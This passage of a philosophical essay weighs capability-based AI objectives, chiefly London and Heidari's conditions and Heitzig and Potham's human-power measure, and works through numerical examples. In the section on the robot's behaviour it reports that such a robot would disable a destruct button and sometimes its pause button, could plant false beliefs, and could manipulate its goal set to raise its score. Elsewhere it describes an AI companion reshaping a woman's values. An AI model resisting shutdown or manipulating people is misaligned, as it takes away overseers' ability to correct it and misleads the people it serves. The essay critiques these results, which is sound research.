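### Does condition 2 forbid ordinary competition?

Suppose two people apply for the same job, each has a life with that job in her M, and neither has an alternative as good. If the job was open to both beforehand and a fair hiring tool picks one of them, it breaks condition 2 for the applicant it turns down. Picking that applicant instead would break the condition for the other, and picking nobody would break it for both, so the employer has no permissible choice.

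The difficulty arises because the model defines Q for one person at a time, and two people may not both be able to live their best lives. One solution is to say that the job was never in either applicant's Q, since neither could make the employer choose her. Each could only apply and receive fair consideration, and a fair tool preserves that option.

This makes ordinary competition permissible, but only because the baseline includes *fair* consideration. Suppose the baseline were instead whatever an applicant could get with the existing tool. If that tool is biased and would always reject her, the job was never open to her, so rejecting her takes nothing away. To condemn the biased tool and allow the fair one, we need to know what kind of consideration she was entitled to, which the model doesn't define.

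London and Heidari's definition of coercion includes an exception for people who have an independent right to impose a restriction. A similar exception in condition 2 would let employers choose between applicants and would allow restrictions on life plans that harm others. London and Heidari say that people are entitled to pursue reasonable plans that do not impinge on anyone else's basic entitlements, but their formula for M has no such limit. Without the exception, a program that blocks scam calls breaks condition 2 for a swindler whose considered aim in life is to get rich by fraud. But adding the exception would make condition 2 depend on a separate theory of what rights people have.

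The baseline also changes over time. If a woman comes to rely on a free meal-planning assistant, the best lives open to her may depend on it. A company that then withdraws it breaks condition 2, although a company that never offered one has done nothing wrong. London and Heidari point out that such dependence makes people vulnerable. A duty to keep the service running seems right for a device that someone needs to live safely, but applying that duty to every app might discourage companies from offering help at all.

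London and Heidari acknowledge that they do not say how to rank different stakeholders' interests, which they regard as a question of justice. For mass-market products, they suggest defining assistance by the common or average life plans of the intended users. This may be a practical way to estimate benefits, but it cannot replace condition 2, which matters most to people with unusual goals.

### People who start below a threshold

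The 2023 version's formula for the first form of assistance has a flaw. The formula requires that, for every life in the old Q*, the new Q* contain one that is at least as good, and that, for at least one life in the old Q*, it contain one that is better.

Suppose the older woman has a fall, and every life open to her now scores 2 for health. Since the threshold is 3, her Q* is empty. An AI system then helps her recover, and her health score rises to 5. The first part of the formula holds trivially. The second part fails, because the old Q* contained no life for the new one to improve on. By the formula, her recovery does not improve her real freedom.

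This can't be what London and Heidari intend, since they write that the most significant benefits are those that lift people above a threshold they could not reach before. The same flaw affects their example of people trapped in collapsed buildings. They notice the corresponding gap in condition 1 and say in a footnote that if Q* is empty to begin with, the minimum obligation is not to impede the person's access to basic capabilities further.

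The second form of assistance will often cover these cases, because M can contain something even when Q* is empty, and most people can pursue their life plans better when they are healthy. It may not cover someone who has stopped hoping for better health and no longer counts it among her goals. Adaptive preferences like hers are a main reason for having thresholds, so the flaw matters most in the cases where the capabilities approach has the most to add.

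We can easily repair the formula by comparing the lives in Q when Q* is empty. This would also count help that lifts someone above one threshold while she remains below another. A rule that only checked whether Q* was no longer empty would not count that help.

### How could a system learn a life plan?

To apply condition 2, a system needs to know how a person would judge every life in M, including lives she has never tried. The more goals she has, the less often one life is better than another on all of them, so M tends to grow and the system has more to learn. Her behaviour is an unreliable guide because, as London and Heidari accept, people often act on desires that conflict with their life plans. They do not provide a method for telling these desires apart from life plans, but they suggest combining the model with procedures for consulting stakeholders, such as capability sensitive design.

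Even a system with complete information about a person's life plan might protect her too little. If a woman has learned not to want a career, a life with a career may not be in her M. A system that hides job advertisements from her can then meet condition 2, and it also meets condition 1 if she stays above the thresholds. London and Heidari require her values to be considered and well informed, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point about adaptation applies here too, because she may not be missing any facts. The model therefore guards against adaptive preferences only up to the thresholds.

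London and Heidari also treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. Ji objects that people make many important decisions before they have a settled plan that anyone could assist. A student may choose computer science because AI makes it look like a good career, even as AI changes the entry-level jobs she hopes to get. AI systems influence what people come to want by ranking some paths above others and encouraging people to follow them.

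The older woman's case shows why this is a problem for condition 2. Suppose an AI companion keeps telling her that independence is overrated, until family is all she cares about. Her own home then scores 4 and her daughter's 8, so only her daughter's home is in M. If someone now imposes the monitor in her own home, condition 2 holds, although it failed under her earlier values. The model doesn't specify which values to use. If we always use the later ones, a system can make an interaction permissible by persuading her first.

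London and Heidari can partly answer this objection. The central capabilities include practical reason, so a system that left her unable to form or revise a life plan would break condition 1. But most influence is milder. Ji wants systems to disclose what they cannot predict and which values their advice assumes, to keep alternatives visible before people commit, and to help people return to paths they gave up because of bad advice. These requirements could supplement the two conditions, but they also leave open how much influence is acceptable. Ji accepts that teachers and parents shape what people want too.

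London and Heidari do not currently intend anyone to code the model as an automatic compliance check, and they expect ethical and technical difficulties for anyone who tries. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, uses "ethics in AI" to mean the study of how to build moral commitments into a system's data, training and measures of success. London and Heidari describe what developers should aim at in that work, but developers still have to find out from the people affected what their life plans are, and ask again when those plans change.

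## Can an AI system be given human capability as its goal without a list of what matters?

London and Heidari take their thresholds from Nussbaum's list, so their model inherits a long dispute about whether anyone should write such a list.

### The dispute over the list

Nussbaum wants every country to put her ten central capabilities into its constitution. Critics think this is paternalistic and leaves citizens too little to decide. She replies that the list is abstract and open to revision, that each society should work out the details for itself, and that the list secures opportunities, which people are free not to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a philosopher can offer a list as one citizen's contribution to a democratic debate. An AI developer can't use this defence as easily, because a system with the list built in will act on it whether or not anyone has agreed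 to it.

Sen faces the opposite charge, that his version is too empty to guide anyone. He says that capabilities are freedoms to do and be what people "have reason to value", and that public reasoning should settle which ones count, but he has never explained in detail how. What people "have reason to value" could mean at least three things: what a person has herself concluded is valuable, what she would value after proper reflection or debate, or what is valuable whatever she thinks. If a man has never considered learning to read, an AI assistant has no reason to make it possible for him under the first interpretation, but it does under the third. Sen replies that a theorist who fixed the list would be making the decision for the people concerned, and that different purposes need different lists. He uses particular lists in his own empirical work.

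The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns proposed a middle course in a 2003 article on gender inequality, which sets out rules for choosing a list. Those choosing should state the list openly and defend it, justify their method, and fit the level of detail to the purpose. They should also draw up an ideal list before cutting it down to what is feasible, and leave out nothing important. These rules make a bad list easier to criticise. But two groups could follow all of them and still arrive at different lists, and a company whose AI system serves both groups would have to choose between them.

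### Power as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to do without a list. They cite Sen as their inspiration. They think London and Heidari's approach requires an AI system to have a deep understanding of meaning, and that the list it needs is hard to compile. Their own system would increase people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals. It would not try to find out which goals people actually have, because goals change and behaviour is poor evidence of them.

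A goal, in this model, is a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as achieved. The robot needs a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of how each person would act if she had a given goal. It then goes through five steps:

1. For each person and goal, it estimates *C*, the discounted chance that she would reach the goal if she pursued it. *C* is 1 if the goal is already achieved, and each step of waiting multiplies it by a number slightly below 1. If that number is 0.99, a goal she is sure to reach in ten steps has a *C* of about 0.90.
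2. It combines these into her individual power, *I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, where the sum runs over all her possible goals. If she can choose among *k* goals and be sure of reaching any of them without delay, *I* is log₂ *k* bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliability. Two certain goals then give her 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give her 0 bits.
3. It combines everyone's power into *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), where the sum runs over people. A higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power.
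4. It works out long-term power, *L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^*t* 2^(−η*P*))^ρ], where the sum runs over future times *t* and E is the average over possible futures. The number γ, which is below 1, discounts later times, and η and ρ penalise uneven and uncertain power.
5. It chooses actions by soft maximisation, so that actions leading to more long-term power are more likely but not certain. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation might push those to terrible levels.

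The third step shows how much the robot favours the weak. Suppose one person can reach 16 goals with certainty and another can reach 2, and that ξ = 1. The theory allows any positive ξ.

| Situation | First person | Second person | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 goals (4 bits) | 2 goals (1 bit) | 0.83 |
| First person's goals double | 32 goals (5 bits) | 2 goals (1 bit) | 0.91 |
| Second person's goals double | 16 goals (4 bits) | 4 goals (2 bits) | 1.68 |

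Two extra goals for the second person raise *P* about ten times as much as sixteen extra goals for the first.

### What the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms. For individual power, they assume that the labels of goals don't matter, that each goal contributes independently, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. It follows that *I* depends on a sum over goals. They also assume that power grows when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, and that delaying all goals equally never changes which situation ranks higher. Each term in the sum must then be *C* raised to a power above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that power add up across unrelated parts of life.

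The axioms don't settle the value of ζ, but Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 by symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance picks the outcome whatever she does, nature has all the power. They think she should then have −log₂ *k* bits, which requires ζ = 2.

For *P*, the main axioms are that it doesn't matter who is who, that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The axioms leave more choice in the formulas for time and uncertainty. Of the three forms allowed, Heitzig and Potham pick the ones that discourage unevenness and risk. They also admit that simple discounting in *C* is a pragmatic choice.

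The first axiom about individual power assumes that all goals should count alike, so the proofs show what follows from that assumption but don't justify it.

### Why count goals and not influence?

An older measure, "empowerment", does not refer to goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as how much an agent's actions can influence future states, measured in bits. Later researchers proposed that AI assistants should maximise the empowerment of the people they help.

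*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can give someone either a board of seven switches that affect nothing she might want, or controls that let her reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the board gives her 9 bits of empowerment and the controls about 3.7. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the board, and she could reach none of her goals. If it maximised her individual power instead, it would give her the controls, but only because someone left the patterns of switches out of the set of goals.

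An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants that moved boxes around small grids shared by a user and a bystander. Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some blocked the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it never helped the user. When Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where it had been reduced, and didn't change significantly in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

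Heitzig and Potham's *P* includes everyone affected, so it rules out simply ignoring bystanders. But Yang and colleagues tested a different measure with equal weights, and their result suggests that protecting bystanders will leave users worse off.

### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out how the robot would behave in several simple situations. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, because a person may have given a command by mistake, and because waiting before an irreversible step lets her change her mind. In one case, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the robot acts on her first command, the discounted chance that she gets what she wants is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, so the robot asks once and then obeys. Asking a second time would lower the chance slightly, because she may fail to confirm a correct command.

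The robot would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham expect it to follow helpful social norms and usually divide resources equally, though they don't formally prove the claim about norms.

The robot's acceptance of correction is less reassuring. It would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently remove the help it gives. In one numerical example, where its help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, the robot keeps the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at any given opportunity is below about one in eleven. The robot is more likely to disable the pause button when it estimates that it helps more, so a system that overestimated its usefulness would be more likely to disable the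 button when people most needed it.

Another result is that the robot limits how many options it offers, because people who choose imperfectly are less likely to get what they want from a very long menu. Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but with ζ = 2 the limit is still high. Suppose someone picks the option she wants from a pair about 95% of the time. By their formula, the best menu for her has about 19 options, from which she would get the one she wants only 53% of the time. With five options she would succeed 83% of the time, but the robot scores that menu lower. A patient choosing a treatment would surely prefer the menu of five. A larger ζ would shorten the menu.

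Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them reach more goals, and that it might gain more power than the people it is helping. They suggest a penalty for creating false beliefs.

These results assume that the robot has an accurate model of the world and of how people pursue each possible goal. Most of the formal results also involve a single person, and some involve a robot that maximises fully or considers only the present. They give little indication of what would happen in a city.

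The one experiment, reported in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), is small. It tested an earlier version of the objective, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, on a grid with one robot and one simulated human. The human's goal was to reach a green square behind a locked door. The robot wasn't given this goal, and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

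This shows that a robot can learn to help without guessing what someone wants. But unlocking the door served most of the human's possible goals, and the robot never had to choose between people because there was only one. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on larger-scale estimates and tests, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes empowerment beyond small test worlds. One of its agents built a house in the game Crafter, but that agent was increasing its own empowerment, not anyone else's.

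### The hitman and the victim

Ratti and Graves use the ability to become a hitman as an example of a capability that doesn't matter morally. Nussbaum's list leaves it out, but Heitzig and Potham's measure counts it, because a rival's death is a possible state of the world like any other. The ability to cause that death adds as much to someone's power as the ability to cure a neighbour's illness.

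But murder takes away the victim's power, and Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the person with 16 goals gains a gun, and with it a seventeenth goal, killing the person with 2 goals. When the robot estimates one person's chances, it averages over the goals that other people might have. If it gives all seventeen equal weight, the second person's chance of reaching each of her goals falls from 1 to 16/17. *P* then falls from 0.83 to 0.68, so the robot has a reason to withhold the gun.

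This reply is only as good as the robot's estimate of the danger, which comes from counting goals. The robot would give a peaceful farmer and a gangster the same one-in-seventeen chance of wanting to kill. If we divided the gangster's harmless goals more finely, murder would become a smaller share of the total and he would seem safer. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could learn which goals people are likely to have. That would help, but the robot would then be guessing people's goals after all.

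The ability to torment animals adds to a person's power, and because the sum includes only humans, the animals' suffering does not lower it. Even when the robot withholds the gun, it counts the missed opportunity to commit murder as a loss, which Nussbaum's theory does not.

### Does the result depend on how finely we divide goals?

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that if we accept a few plausible-looking axioms, a set with more options always offers more freedom than a set with fewer. Sen objected that a choice among three terrible options does not give a person as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. He concluded that we can't judge how much freedom people have without considering what they value.

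Heitzig and Potham's measure is more refined than a simple count because it allows for delay and unreliability, but Sen's objection still applies. Suppose a prisoner can arrange the objects in her cell in sixteen ways, each a possible goal. She has 4 bits of power. A free woman who can choose only between two good careers has 1 bit, so the robot would help the free woman first.

In a 1993 review of Sen's work, the economist Robert Sugden questioned whether anyone could put the approach into practice, since reasonable people disagree about the good life and nobody had worked out how to value sets of options. He later argued that opportunity is valuable because it lets people get whatever they might come to desire, and that asking what they have reason to desire invites others to overrule them. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality between goals is close to this view. But someone who refuses to judge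 which goals are worth having still has to decide how to tell one goal from another.

That decision can greatly change the result. Suppose the second person in the earlier example can live in the north or the south, and we distinguish eight towns in each region, any of which she can choose. She now has 16 goals instead of 2, and *P* rises from 0.83 to 3, although nothing in the world has changed. If we divided everyone's goals in the same way, everyone would gain the same number of bits and their ranking would stay the same. The problem arises when we describe some people's goals, or some kinds of goal, in more detail than others.

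Describing goals in finer detail can also lower someone's power. Suppose a woman can be sure of having a warm house, but chance decides which of eight temperatures it will be. If we replace the goal of a warm house with eight equally likely goals, one for each temperature, the sum falls from 1 to 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, and she loses 3 bits of power.

Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and say that the choice of goals allows both error and manipulation. As one remedy, they consider treating each possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the separate list but makes the answer depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states. They rejected a similar idea in their 2025 paper, partly because it would behave badly when someone refined the model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot told to maximise individual power can manipulate the choice of goals to improve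 its score. They don't claim that this measure or empowerment would be a safe objective on its own.

Heitzig and Potham mainly suggest deriving the set of goals from what large language models have learned about the world and about human aims. The language model's training data would therefore help determine what counts as a goal, and no author would have to defend the result, whereas Nussbaum has to defend her list.

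### How much of the capabilities approach survives?

The measure keeps Sen's focus on opportunities, so a person's power doesn't fall if she chooses to fast when she could eat. The measure also reflects conversion factors, since *C* depends on what she could achieve with her abilities in her surroundings, not just on what she owns.

Heitzig and Potham's approach handles adaptive preferences better than London and Heidari's second condition does. Even if a woman has learned not to want a career, Heitzig and Potham's robot would assess whether she could have one if she wanted it.

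The measure captures other parts of the approach less well. Sen insists that we look at which combinations of things a person can do. Suppose there are four possible goals: having a job, looking after one's children properly, doing both, and doing neither. A poor single parent who can't do both can reach three of them, which gives her 1.58 bits. Someone who can do both has 2 bits. The parent's score is lower, but it would be just as low if she had lost any other option instead of the combination that matters most.

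Nussbaum's thresholds disappear too. With ξ = 1, the robot won't take away one person's last choice between two goals to benefit one other person who also has only two, however large the benefit. But if three people have two goals each, the robot would favour leaving one of them with a single goal in order to give the other two eight each, because *P* would rise from −0.58 to −0.32. Gabriel's scapegoat is therefore unprotected again. A higher ξ protects each person against larger groups, but it would have to be about 33 to protect one person against everyone else on earth. Even then, it would protect her last choice, whatever that was, and not her health or bodily integrity.

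The measure also has trouble with changes in population. In the first example, *P* would rise from 0.83 to 4 if the second person died and the robot stopped counting her. The robot must therefore keep counting people after they die. It would also have a reason to prevent births, because each new person adds a term to the sum, which lowers *P*. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems when the approach is applied on a large scale.

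So the measure keeps the idea that opportunity matters but drops most of the approach's account of which opportunities matter and what each person is owed. Its recommendations are most sensible for things that help with almost any goal, such as an unlocked door or a reliable income.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using it as a limit on an AI system with another task, so that the system may act only if it doesn't expect people's total power to decline. That use seems safer, because the system would have less reason to seek high scores that depend on how someone has divided up the goals. To protect individuals as Nussbaum does, the limit would have to apply to each person separately, and someone would have to say which of that person's goals it covered.
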